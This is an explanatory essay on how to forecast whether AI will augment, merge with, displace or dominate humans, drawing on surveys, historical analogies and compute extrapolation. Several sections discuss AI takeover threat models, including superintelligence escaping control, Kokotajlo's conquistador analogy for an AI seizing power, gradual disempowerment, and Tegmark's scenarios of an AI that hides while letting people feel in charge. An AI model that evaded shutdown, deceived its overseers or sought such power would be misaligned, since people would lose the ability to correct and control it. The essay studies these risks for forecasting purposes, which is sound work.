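# Forecasting whether AI will augment, merge with, displace or dominate humans

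## The four outcomes and how to state them as questions

Forecasts of how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will affect people over the coming decades mostly concern four outcomes. *Augmentation* means AI increases what people can do, while people still do most valued work and make the final decisions. *Merger* means human minds and AI become parts of one system, through brain interfaces, brain emulation (a working software copy of a brain) or similar means. *Displacement* means AI does most of the work people used to do, though people may still hold final authority. *Domination* means people collectively and permanently lose the power to decide their future, either to AI systems or to a few people who command them. Most surveys and papers call this loss *disempowerment*.

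A forecaster's first job, before estimating anything, is to write each outcome so that someone could later check whether it happened.

### Who expects which

The clearest defence of augmentation is "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, summarises their claim that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, the car and the internet, and that people who expect it to end work or human life are mistaken. On this view, AI stays a tool, and people can keep control of it without a technical breakthrough.

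The inventor Ray Kurzweil forecasts that humans will merge with AI. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he used long-term trends of accelerating progress to predict that a coming period of runaway technical change would leave no distinction between human and machine.

Several heads of AI companies expect displacement. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects statements from them and their critics. Sam Altman of OpenAI has written that the price of labour will fall toward zero. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks comparative advantage (the principle that even a weaker party gains by specialising in what it does least badly) will keep people useful for a while, but that in the long run AI will become too good and too cheap for this to help. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, disagrees and expects AI to change jobs and create new ones.

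People who expect domination fall into two camps with little in common politically. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton fear that superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best human minds in every field, will escape everyone's control. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay series *Situational Awareness*, is more concerned with who controls it, because he expects whoever does to be able to overpower everyone who lacks it.

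No past event settles which outcome AI will bring. Steam engines and tractors took over physical work, and people moved into mental work. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that once machines take over mental work too, it is hard to see what people would move into next. Another post, *AI is not normal technology*, objects to the inference that AI belongs with past technologies because its effects arrive gradually. That objection seems right, since displacement and domination could also arrive gradually, but it doesn't show that AI is different. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, concede that rival worldviews can each look like a tautology to the people who hold them. They were also unimpressed by readers who adopted their view because one product, GPT-5, was disappointing.

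### Four terms

The probabilities in these forecasts are degrees of belief, because there are no close precedents to count. A forecaster who gives displacement by 2050 a probability of 20% expects it about as strongly as she expects to draw the one red ball from a bag of five balls. *Calibration* is how closely such probabilities match how often the events happen, so about a fifth of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 20% will happen. A *base rate* is how often an outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases, and most disputes are about which cases belong in that set (the *reference class*). A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of one event assuming that another happens.

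*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, observes that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check calibration. Even a forecaster with an excellent record on questions that close within a year can have none on questions that close in 2060. The review sorts other people's work and offers no new data. Language models drafted most of its prose, which the human team checked and revised.

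### Who does the work, and who decides

The four outcomes answer two separate questions, and a lot of confusion comes from treating them as one.

| Outcome | Who does most of the valued work | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | People, with AI's help | People |
| Merger | Minds that are part human, part AI | The same minds, or some of them |
| Displacement | AI | Possibly still people |
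| Domination | AI or people | AI systems, or a few people who command them |

AI could displace people from work and still leave them in charge, like a rich pensioner who votes and owns shares but does not work. Domination is also possible without displacement, because its definition doesn't require machines to do the jobs. A small group with an obedient AI system might well prefer to keep everyone else at work.

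Merger fits badly because it leaves no clear answer to "who". In *What does a future dominated by AI imply*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding points out that "dominated by AI" could mean machine-learning software in power, brain emulations in power, or humans who stay in power while upgrading their brains with implants and gene technology until most of their intelligence counts as artificial. Kurzweil would call the last of these merger, but someone else could reasonably call it AI domination. "Dominated" can also mean different degrees of power. Vinding notes that a democratic government is mostly in power in its society, while even North Korea's government falls well short of absolute power. The definition above requires a permanent, collective loss, so a temporary one doesn't count, even if it lasts a decade.

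One outcome can also lead to another. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed human participation. If AI removes that need, it also removes the pressure to serve people. Companies that replace workers with AI make more money, and they spend some of it on shaping policy and public opinion in favour of further replacement, which brings in still more. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. None of this requires an AI system to seek power. Amadori and colleagues report a similar argument, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's "intelligence curse", which starts from the observation that rulers who can live off oil tend to neglect schools and liberties.

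*Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted AI progress. This chain depends on that assumption. If AI stalls when it can do half of all jobs, the people in the other half can still withhold their labor. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that the risk is substantial.

A chain like this is where conditional forecasts are useful. Take some invented numbers. A forecaster gives displacement by 2045 an even chance. She gives domination by 2070 a probability of 20% if displacement has happened by 2045, and 4% if it has not. Her overall figure for domination by 2070 is

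0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.12.

Someone who thinks 12% is absurd can now identify the specific number they dispute. Sarma and colleagues also want more conditional forecasts because an official cannot tell from a 20% forecast alone whether a particular policy would raise or lower the probability.

So a forecast without a date is also almost useless, because a single history could contain augmentation in 2030, displacement in 2050 and domination in 2080. Three forecasters who had each predicted one of these would all have been right. Vinding adds that AI dominance might take many decades or even centuries, if it happens at all. The outcomes could also come in a different order. In Aschenbrenner's scenario, a state could seize overwhelming power while most people still have jobs.

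### Two other ways of dividing the future

The physicist Max Tegmark divides the outcomes more finely in his book *Life 3.0*, and Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarizes his twelve scenarios in a line each. Five of them are forms of domination. In Benevolent Dictator, an AI runs society and most people approve. In Zookeeper, an AI keeps some people around like zoo animals. In Conquerors, AI gets rid of humanity by a method people do not understand. In Descendants, AIs replace people so gracefully that people see them as worthy heirs. In Protector God, an AI hides so well that many people doubt it exists.

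The answer to "who decides?" is the same for all five, but hardly anyone would be indifferent between them. Tegmark designed his list to include whether people like the future they live in, which the four outcomes ignore. In the IEEE Spectrum interview *Max Tegmark on Superintelligent AI, Cosmic Apocalypse, and Life 3.0*, he discusses a vote he held on which scenario people would prefer. The section's heading quotes him saying he dislikes being asked what will happen.

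Enslaved God, another scenario on the list, has people confine a superintelligence and use what it produces. It could be displacement or domination, depending on how few the people are and whether they answer to anyone. In the two utopias, Libertarian and Egalitarian, unmodified humans live beside cyborgs and uploads, so only some people merge with AI. Three scenarios contain no superintelligence because a surveillance state bans the research, society goes back to something like Amish life, or humanity destroys itself by other means first. These three fit none of the four outcomes, so a forecaster needs a fifth option, "none of these", to avoid assigning its probability to the other four. That option also covers a stall in AI progress, which is the easiest case to forget. Sarma and colleagues call another such "AI winter" plausible and then leave it aside. Because the outcomes can overlap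 or follow each other, their probabilities need not add up to 100%.

Amadori and colleagues sort expectations about advanced AI into three doctrines. Under the *dominance doctrine*, the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming power over all others. Under the *extinction doctrine*, humanity loses control of superintelligence and dies out or becomes permanently powerless. Under the *replacement doctrine*, AI takes over a large share of human tasks, but states, labour, capital and the rest of the existing order remain recognisable.

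The dominance and extinction doctrines both count as domination in the sense used here, but separating them is useful because their believers agree about nearly everything except whether the operators of a superintelligence could keep it under control. The replacement doctrine is much less useful to a forecaster. It groups LeCun, who expects better jobs, with people who expect almost no jobs, which hides the dispute between augmentation and displacement. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of cause and effect, treats as a separate disagreement whether AI removes tasks but leaves the role in place or becomes a substitute labour force. Seventeen speakers argued that automating routine tasks moves people up to creative and judgement-heavy work. Five argued that automation fills gaps in ageing societies, and two that complex work will still need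 human review. These counts measure how common each argument is, not whether it is sound. None of the three doctrines covers merger.

People do not keep to one doctrine either, as Amadori and colleagues admit. Their evidence for all three includes Amodei. He has written of turning a temporary lead into a durable advantage, described a future in which AI does most jobs within a recognisable world order, and put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10 to 25%. It also matters that Amadori and Miotti, who did the sorting, work at ControlAI, a London group that campaigns for limits on superintelligence, and that their paper ends by calling for international controls. This is no reason to distrust the quotations, which readers can look up, but "extinction" is a loaded name for a doctrine that includes futures in which humanity survives.

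### False disagreement

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages that help break down a question such as "Will AI do most human work by 2040?" *Capability* arrives when a system with the ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. *Deployment* arrives when widely used products and workflows include it. *Societal transformation* begins when the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or geopolitics become measurable at a significant scale.

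Computer scientists usually take the question to be about capability, while economists take it to be about transformation. So a researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, here meaning AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 seem to disagree, but may both be right.

The gap between stages can be long. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories, where productivity gains across the sector trailed the first adoption of electricity by two to four decades. They do not think this figure applies neatly to AI, because software spreads through the cloud, ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and a capable enough AI might help with its own rollout. Anyone who treats a date for one stage as a date for another is making an assumption about this gap, usually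 without noticing.

In 2018, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked attendees of three AI conferences what share of the tasks people are paid to do AI could feasibly take over (*Forecasting Transformative AI*, 2019). The median answer was 21.5% at that time, 40% in five years and 60% in ten. These are estimates of capability, and they look strange if read as estimates of adoption, because employers had plainly not handed a fifth of all paid work to machines by 2018. They also count tasks rather than jobs. As the survey's instructions explained, an AI might do half of a lawyer's tasks without replacing the lawyer. A worse problem is that nobody can say whether the five-year forecast, which fell due in 2023, was right, because no statistical office counts feasibly automatable tasks.

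The wording of a question affects forecasts even apart from which stage it asks about. In an earlier survey, two logically equivalent questions drew median answers of 45 and 120 years. Wording also affects policy advice. Sarma and colleagues describe exercises in 2024 in which participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

The outcomes may not all pass through the same stages. Displacement requires deployment, because an AI system has to be used before it can take anyone's job. Domination might not require it, because a dangerous ability in cyberattack or biology can matter while the system is still inside one laboratory, and secrecy would help a few people who wanted to use AI to dominate others.

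### Writing the questions

*Resolution criteria* are the written rule that decides whether a forecast event has happened. A usable rule has a date, something to measure, a threshold, and a named body that will publish the measurement, with a fallback in case that body stops. This precision narrows the event being forecast. Sarma and colleagues think this is one reason public forecasting platforms give earlier AGI dates than expert surveys do, since a narrowly defined version of AGI is easier to reach than AGI itself. The rule therefore always measures a *proxy*, a stand-in for the outcome, and a forecaster should be able to list what it misses. The four questions below are illustrations, and their thresholds are open to argument.

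**Augmentation.** *In 2040, will the share of 25-to-54-year-olds in paid work across the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) be at least 90% of its 2025 level, and will output per hour worked be at least 50% higher than in 2025?* The OECD publishes both series. The second condition requires growth of about 2.7% a year. Without it, a world in which AI had little effect would count as augmentation.

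Even with both conditions met, the question leaves out who makes the decisions. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a "Hollow Economy", in which measured activity grows explosively but humans have very little control. Such a world could pass this test and still fail the definition. People learn to judge work by first doing routine work, so a firm that automates its entry-level jobs stops training the people who could later check the machines. If it then uses AI to check AI, the checker may have the same blind spots. Employment could stay high while millions of people approve output they cannot assess. The paper also allows that AI-driven practice could avoid this outcome by building expertise faster than the old apprenticeship did, but employment figures would not show which of the two was happening.

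**Displacement.** *In 2045, will labour's share of national income, averaged across the G7 countries, be less than half of its 2025 value?* This proxy is useful in that statistical offices already compute labour's share and nobody has to define AI. It measures only economic transformation, so it will lag behind any advance a laboratory announces.

Labour's share of income can mislead in both directions. It can fall without any AI involvement because rents rise or a few firms gain the power to overcharge. It can also hold up while AI does nearly everything, if the few tasks left to people become scarce and expensive. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a story in which unionised robots join the workforce in 2030 as legal persons with their own earnings. A statistical office that counted those earnings as wages would report a healthy labour share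 in an economy with hardly any human workers. Deliberately trying to break the question exposes this problem, which can be fixed by specifying "income paid to human beings for their work".

**Merger.** *By the end of 2050, will at least ten million people without a medical need have a brain implant through which they exchange words or images with an AI system?* This is the weakest of the four questions. Implants are easy enough to count, but merger requires the person and the AI to form one system, and there is no accepted test for that. Cochlear implants already pass signals directly to the auditory nerve, and few people would say their wearers have merged with the device. The question also leaves out brain emulation, which needs no implant, so a forecaster who cares about emulation has to ask about it separately.

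**Domination.** *On 31 December 2050, will an elected legislature or a court be able to order the shutdown of each of the ten largest AI systems, and see the order carried out within thirty days?* Here "no" is the bad answer. The question relies on an idea similar to the one in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), which treats human control as the standing ability to correct, restrict and replace AI activity. In that sense, people can stop reviewing individual decisions and still have control.

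The weakest part of this question is the phrase "able to." A legal power to shut down an AI system is weak evidence of control if hospitals and power grids run on the system and no minister would dare to switch it off. Amadori and colleagues list this kind of reliance among the ways of losing control. Requiring a real shutdown order or a full drill within the previous five years would help. The question also works poorly for countries without elected legislatures, where the answer may be "no" from the start for reasons unrelated to AI. The makeup of the electorate matters too. In the robot story, humans become a minority of voters and have little power even as a bloc. Parliament still sits and could still shut down an AI system, but on behalf of a mostly robotic public. Tegmark's Protector God would also pass the test every year, because it works by letting people feel in charge.

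The words "for good" are also hard to test, because no observation on a single date can establish that a loss is permanent. The nearest substitute is a run of failures, such as ten years in a row in which no shutdown order succeeds. That moves the resolution date to 2060, and the loss might still prove temporary. In the worst versions of the outcome, nobody would be left to resolve the question, so a forecaster who gave domination a high probability could never be credited for being right.

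## Choosing and testing historical analogies

Forecasters usually start from a historical base rate and adjust it. Calculating the rate is easy, but people tend to choose cases that support what they already believe, such as bank tellers for optimists about work and horses for pessimists.

A forecaster can guard against this by working in a fixed order. She first lists candidate cases, including the ones she dislikes. For each case, she writes down the chain of causes that produced the result, without mentioning AI, and then checks whether AI shares each link. Next, she looks for cases in which the same causes were at work but the result went the other way. She counts the cases last. A count taken from memory leaves out most of the cases in which nothing dramatic happened, because those rarely become famous.

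### Bank tellers and chess teams

The cash machine is the standard example of a machine that took over a worker's main task and left the worker employed. Between 1985 and 2002, the number of cash machines in the United States rose from 60,000 to 352,000, while the number of bank tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000, according to Econlife (2015), an economics site. The economist James Bessen, writing for the IMF (2015), explained that the machines cut the staff of an average urban branch from 20 tellers to 13 between 1988 and 2004. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches grew by 43%.

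Those two figures nearly cancel. With 65% of the staff per branch and 1.43 times as many branches, total staff would be 93% of the original number. The national total held up, so something else must have contributed, perhaps growth outside the cities. Cash machines probably didn't cause the whole 43% increase in branches, because American lawmakers were loosening limits on where banks could open branches in the same period.

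Cash machines made bank branches cheaper while people still wanted branches, but online banking then reduced that demand. The number of American bank branches peaked at more than 90,000 in 2010 and has since fallen by roughly 20,000, according to the Richmond Fed (2025), a regional arm of the US central bank. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports that teller employment has fallen by nearly 30% since 2010, and job postings by almost two thirds. *Tellers*, by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, counts 339,200 tellers in 2025 and projects 294,500 in 2035, a drop of 13% in a decade when the Bureau expects total employment to grow by 3%. The Bureau attributes the decline to customers depositing checks by phone and having less reason to visit a branch.

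In 2004, the effect of cash machines on bank tellers would have looked like augmentation. The machines made a service cheaper, customers bought more of it, and each extra unit still needed a person. AI clearly makes services cheaper, and in many trades customers may buy more as a result, but it is doubtful that each extra unit will still need a person. Cash machines could not sell a mortgage or calm an angry customer, so tellers had other tasks to move into, whereas AI systems are taking on a widening range of tasks. A later section covers economic models of how quickly people can move to other tasks.

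Chess went through the same phases. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A year later Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. In 2005 an online tournament allowed any mixture of people and machines, and two American amateurs with a few ordinary computers won it against teams that included grandmasters. They were good at judging which program to trust in which position. For years afterwards their win was the favourite evidence that a person plus a machine beats a machine alone.

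Chess programs kept improving, and by the late 2010s they were so much stronger than any person that a human partner who overruled one was more likely to add a mistake than to remove one. The crossover is hard to date because few tournaments for human-computer teams were still running by then, but the human contribution lasted one or two decades after Deep Blue. Chess is an unusually harsh test, since the rules never change and everyone agrees on what counts as winning. A lawyer's client, by contrast, may not know what she wants until someone talks to her. Professional chess is also doing fine, because audiences pay to watch people play each other.

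Machines augmented both bank tellers and chess players, but only temporarily. A forecaster who counts these cases should therefore treat them as stronger evidence for augmentation in 2035, say, than in 2060.

### Horses

Demand for horses grew during the first century of mechanization. Railways needed horse-drawn wagons to carry goods to and from stations, and the number of horses and mules in the United States grew about sixfold between 1840 and 1900. It peaked at more than 25 million in the late 1910s. Then tractors and trucks spread, and by 1960 only about 3 million were left.

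Working horses supplied only pulling power. Once an engine could supply that power for less than the price of a horse's feed and care, the horse was no longer worth keeping. In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief argued that people's role as the most important factor of production would shrink as the horse's had.

Tractors also provide the best counterexample to Leontief's comparison, because they replaced farm workers as well as horses. Farm workers fell from about 40% of the American workforce in 1900 to about 2% in 2000, yet displaced workers and their children found work in factories and offices because they could do many more things than horses could. The dispute over the comparison is therefore about whether AI will leave people with other work that employers will pay for. Past machines always have, but none of them could also learn the jobs people moved to. People, like horses, cost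 money to feed and house, so if the market price of human work fell below that cost, people could not live on their wages even if there were always some task left for them to do.

Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, both then at MIT, replied to the comparison in 2015 by pointing out that people, unlike horses, own capital and can vote. Ownership and votes could help displaced people live well and keep control, so they make it less likely that displacement would lead to domination, but they do little to make displacement itself less likely. Even against domination, their protection is limited. Many people own almost nothing, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that ordinary people would lose political influence as their labour stopped mattering. Voters could also choose to slow displacement, for example by reserving certain jobs for people, which horses could not do.

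Also, the horse count measures population, while the displacement question is about work. The number of American horses has since recovered to several million, but people keep most of them for riding and sport.

### The bacterium inside the cell

The usual precedent for merger is the origin of complex cells, about two billion years ago. Animals, plants and fungi are made of these cells, which most likely began as a union between a bacterium and an archaeon, a different kind of single-celled organism, according to *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*. Both organisms had been able to live and reproduce alone, but after the union they could reproduce only together. The bacterium's descendants became mitochondria, the parts of the cell that supply most of its energy.

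Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that people and AI could go through such a transition. Natural selection acts on anything that varies, reproduces and passes its traits on. People do all three and AI devices don't, but Rainey thinks a law could easily get round this by requiring everyone to carry an AI device and to copy its contents onto a new device for each child. Pairs of person and device would then vary, and "child" pairs would resemble "parent" pairs. Some pairs would leave more descendants, and selection would favour people and devices that work well together until neither could do without the other. Rainey calls such an outside arrangement *scaffolding*, because the partners would eventually stay together without it. He notes that parents already hand down phones with their apps and data.

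Rainey's evidence that scaffolding works comes from bacteria. Researchers took two strains of one species that differed only in colour, one glowing red and the other green, and grew equal mixtures of them in the 60 central wells of a plastic plate. Every 48 hours they chose 30 wells, moved two samples of about a hundred cells from each into fresh wells, and discarded the other 30. When they chose wells at random, the green strain took over because it grows faster. When they chose the wells closest to an even mixture, both strains were still present after 35 rounds. The mixture lasted because the researchers, acting from outside, kept discarding the wells that drifted from it. Rainey predicts that the strains would go on to evolve a bond of their own, and supports this prediction with mathematical models.

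The bacteria completed 35 rounds in 70 days, whereas 35 human generations would take about 900 years. Rainey describes the transition as "imminently realizable", and a government could pass such a law next year, but the human half of each pair would still evolve only as fast as people reproduce. By 2050, selection would have had roughly one human generation to act. The AI half could change much faster, which suggests that habit and convenience would make people dependent on their devices long before selection did.

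Many species live together without merging. People have always carried gut bacteria, for example, but the two have not become one organism. Rainey says that for this to happen, mothers would have to pass the microbes to their babies with no mixing afterwards. Some insects meet that condition, and their bacteria cannot live without them. Today's AI systems fall far short of it, because a company that updates one model for all its customers wipes out the differences between devices that selection would need, and a person can change supplier at any time. Rainey answers the objection that a hammer would qualify as well as a phone by arguing that AI can learn from its user and respond, which a hammer does only in the most limited sense.

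Rainey's idea of a merged unit also differs from merger as defined above. Rainey's unit reproduces together, whereas merger here means minds that form one system. Someone with an inherited phone could belong to Rainey's unit without any mental connection to the phone, and a childless person with a brain implant would not belong however close the connection. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, in *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, stresses that Rainey's later paper does not predict that the transition will happen, and only sets out how to recognise it. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to the journal issue that carried the 2023 paper, describes proposals of this kind as more speculative than the rest of the field.

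A forecaster can still use the cell analogy to ask which partner keeps control. Mitochondria have lost most of their genes to the cell that houses them. In Rainey's own worst case, a state or a religious group biases the algorithms that everyone has to inherit. That future would be both merger, by his definition, and domination by a few people.

### Conquistadors and other humans

In a 2020 essay for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, Daniel Kokotajlo used three conquests to argue that an AI system could take over the world without first becoming stronger than everyone else combined. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and captured the Aztec capital in 1521. Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and a plague. He took the emperor hostage and ruled through puppet emperors. Afonso de Albuquerque,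 usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean from states far richer than Portugal, some of which had more cannon than he did.

Kokotajlo doesn't think better weapons alone explain the Spanish and Portuguese conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home. He attributes the rest to experience, because the Spanish and Portuguese had practised this kind of conquest elsewhere and made better plans and alliances. He offers this as a non-expert's guess, and it has an obvious weakness, since the winners of any war seem cunning in hindsight.

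Historians object first to the claim that 500 Spaniards toppled the Aztec empire. That claim leaves out tens of thousands of Mesoamerican warriors, guides and translators, according to a rebuttal published by Oxford University Press (2021) that draws on the historian Matthew Restall. The Publishers Weekly review of Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* says he describes the conquest as in many respects a civil war between natives. Kokotajlo gives similar figures, with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 allies at the final assault, so the objection applies more to the popular story than to his essay. It does change the mechanism, because the Spaniards joined one side of a local conflict, took control of their own coalition and then broke their treaties, rather than defeating a much larger force alone.

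Cortés also came close to failing. He had to flee the Aztec capital on 30 June 1520. He lost two thirds of his men according to the American Historical Association's *Some interpretive ideas*, or half the Spaniards and thousands of their allies according to University of Warwick lecture notes. He recovered in Tlaxcala, a city hostile to the Aztecs. If the Tlaxcalans had turned him away, his expedition would probably have failed and would not serve as a precedent.

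The other objection is that European viruses were at least as important as military technology, as Macmillan's textbook discussion *Making Historical Arguments* suggests. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital while Cortés was regrouping in Tlaxcala, and it killed the new ruler, so it probably helped him in the siege of 1521. But it came too late to explain how he entered the city and took an emperor hostage in 1519. Kokotajlo adds that smallpox also struck Cortés's allies, and that plague played no part in Afonso's success. Even so, two of Kokotajlo's three cases involve an epidemic. The cautious version of his lesson is that a small force with a moderate advantage can win when its opponents are already in chaos.

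Rival companies and states already compete to use AI systems, as the Tlaxcalans competed with the Aztecs, and Kokotajlo suggests that a takeover might start with people who have AI advisers beating people who do not. The last link is the disputed one. Cortés had aims of his own and men who would follow him when he broke his word, but sixteenth-century evidence cannot settle whether AI systems will have aims of their own or whether many copies would act on those aims together.

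The conquistadors had some failures, though Kokotajlo defends his choice of cases by saying there were not many to set against their successes. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated on the Mexican coast in 1520, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and four of them reached Mexico eight years later. Afonso attacked Aden in 1513 and could not take it. In a later encounter, American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, but within a few decades Japan had copied Western industry and weapons and kept its independence. It could do this because it had a working government and, above all, time.

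A much older case is the disappearance of the other human species. A hundred thousand years ago, *Homo sapiens* shared the world with Neanderthals, Denisovans and at least two small-bodied species on islands in Southeast Asia. As far as the fossils show, the others were all gone by about 30,000 years ago. Researchers still disagree over how much was due to competition and how much to climate or the small size of Neanderthal groups, and Neanderthal brains were as large as ours, so the extinctions don't prove that the cleverer species wins, though people often cite them as proof. Most people outside Africa also carry a little Neanderthal DNA, so the two species merged to a small extent.

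The count also depends on which relatives of humans are included. No other human species survived, but chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans did, and human decisions largely determine where they live and how many there are. The apes are the closer parallel for domination because they lost control without dying out. However, people are designing AI, which gives them a chance to shape their successor that neither group had.

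### How often technology jumps

Japan had decades to catch up and the Aztecs had two years, so someone forecasting AI domination wants to know whether AI ability might leap ahead faster than others can respond. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) looked for such leaps in past technologies and measured them in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a measure stood at 600 units and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new machine reached 800 five years later, that would be a hundred years of progress in five, so the machine would have arrived 95 years early. AI Impacts recorded every jump of more than ten years and called those of at least a hundred years large. It called a jump robust if it judged the earlier trend clear enough to show that the new point lay outside it.

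The study covered 38 trends in about 21 areas, including ship size, bridge spans, explosives and chess programs, though Grace's summary, *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), gives 37. Twenty trends had at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and twelve of them, or 32% of the sample, had one that was both large and robust. Ten events produced all the large, robust jumps. The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to jump, so they treat 32% as something like an upper bound.

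The ten events are better evidence than the percentage. Over a thousand years, explosives went from about half the power of TNT to twice its power, weight for weight, and in 1945 the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but this didn't speed up Atlantic crossings until one could fly the whole way. Grace thinks an observer could have predicted the similar jump from intercontinental missiles. A forecaster can look for such thresholds in AI, where an ability might improve for years without any effect and then suddenly become good enough to use unsupervised.

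Other jumps mattered very little. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years. It isn't clearly a jump, because it came about 400 years ahead of a straight or exponential trend but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic curve, the accelerating shape that some forecasters also fit to the growth of the world economy.

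The same data also show how much a base rate depends on the reference class. Take the question of whether some important measure of AI ability will make a large, robust jump in the next 25 years. AI Impacts found 0.001 such jumps per trend per year. If the right class is years, the chance is

1 − 0.999^25 ≈ 2.5%.

AI Impacts also found that 1.4% of new data points in a trend were large, robust jumps. If the right class is new records, and AI sets one a year on this measure, the chance is

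1 − 0.986^25 ≈ 30%.

With four records a year, it is 76%. Both classes are defensible. Counting years assumes that the chance of a jump depends on how much time passes, while counting records assumes that it depends on the number of attempts. Records look like the better fit for a field with many laboratories and a lot of money, but when a field sets records every few months, most are small steps, so each one is less likely to be a leap. The study's two AI trends offer a narrower class. They are the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and the 2012 image-recognition result of AlexNet, the neural network that set off the deep-learning boom. Neither contained a jump of more than ten years of progress, though AI Impacts had only two earlier years of competition results to compare AlexNet with.

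The definition causes a worse problem than the choice of class. A hundred years of progress is a modest leap for bridges, but for something that doubles every year it means a factor of about 10^30, which no laboratory will produce overnight. AI could therefore show no such jump and still surprise everyone. A lead of two or three years might be enough for domination, but AI Impacts recorded only jumps of more than ten years. To get a base rate for smaller jumps, someone would have to go through the 38 trends again and count those of two or three years.

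## Extrapolating computing power and AI ability

AI Impacts measured leaps against a smooth trend, and most forecasts about AI assume that the trend will stay smooth. They start from *compute*, the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Companies buy more compute every year and its price falls fairly steadily, so forecasters can project it further ahead than almost anything else about AI. They then have to estimate how able AI will become with that much compute, and after that what people will still do, with less evidence at each step.

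### Brains as a measure of compute

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote the best-known forecast of this kind. She asked how much compute it would take, using 2020 methods, to train AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew, so she took several estimates from biology, now known as *biological anchors*, and gave each a weight. She then estimated when someone would be able and willing to pay for that much compute.

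The smallest anchor is the calculation a human brain does while its owner grows up. If a brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP per second, and a person needs about 10^9 seconds (32 years) to become a fully trained adult, the total is

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP.

Published estimates put the training of GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is twenty times the lifetime anchor, yet GPT-4 could pass many exams but could not hold down an adult's job. This doesn't count heavily against Cotra, who gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%. The largest training runs have also passed a higher version of the anchor. Serious estimates of the brain's computation run up to about 10^17 FLOP per second, rather than 10^15, which would raise the anchor to 10^26, but published estimates for the largest training runs of 2025, such as that of xAI's Grok 4, are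 around 5 × 10^26. The anchor more likely fell short because it leaves out evolution, which did a great deal to shape the brain before a baby starts learning.

Cotra's largest anchor is her estimate of the computation done by every animal's nervous system since the first neurons, about 10^41 FLOP. This is probably far too high, because most of those animals were not under much pressure to become clever. It is still useful as a ceiling, and is about 2 × 10^14 times the estimate for training Grok 4.

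Companies can close a gap like that with larger training runs or with better algorithms, which get more out of each FLOP. Cotra forecast the first well but badly underestimated the second, according to a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, quoted by a commenter under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. She came close on spending and the price of compute, and more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and they improved by 200%. Her figure came mainly from one paper, which tracked how much less compute it took each year to match AlexNet.

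Suppose companies multiply the compute of their largest run by four each year, starting from Grok 4. If algorithms improve by 30% a year, effective compute grows by a factor of 4 × 1.3 = 5.2 a year and reaches the evolution anchor after 20 years. If they improve by 200% a year, the factor is 4 × 3 = 12 and it takes 13 years. Neither is a real forecast, since fourfold growth for 13 years multiplies compute by 67 million, which no economy could pay for. But a forecaster could get the spending right, which looks like the hard part, and still be seven years out because she took the rate of algorithmic progress from one paper.

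### Time horizons

The anchors also give a forecaster no way to track ability as it rises. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, allow this only for a short time. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best systems score so close to the maximum that the test can't tell them apart. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* adds that nobody can forecast how the AI of 2035 will score on a test, because nobody has yet written a test hard enough to challenge it.

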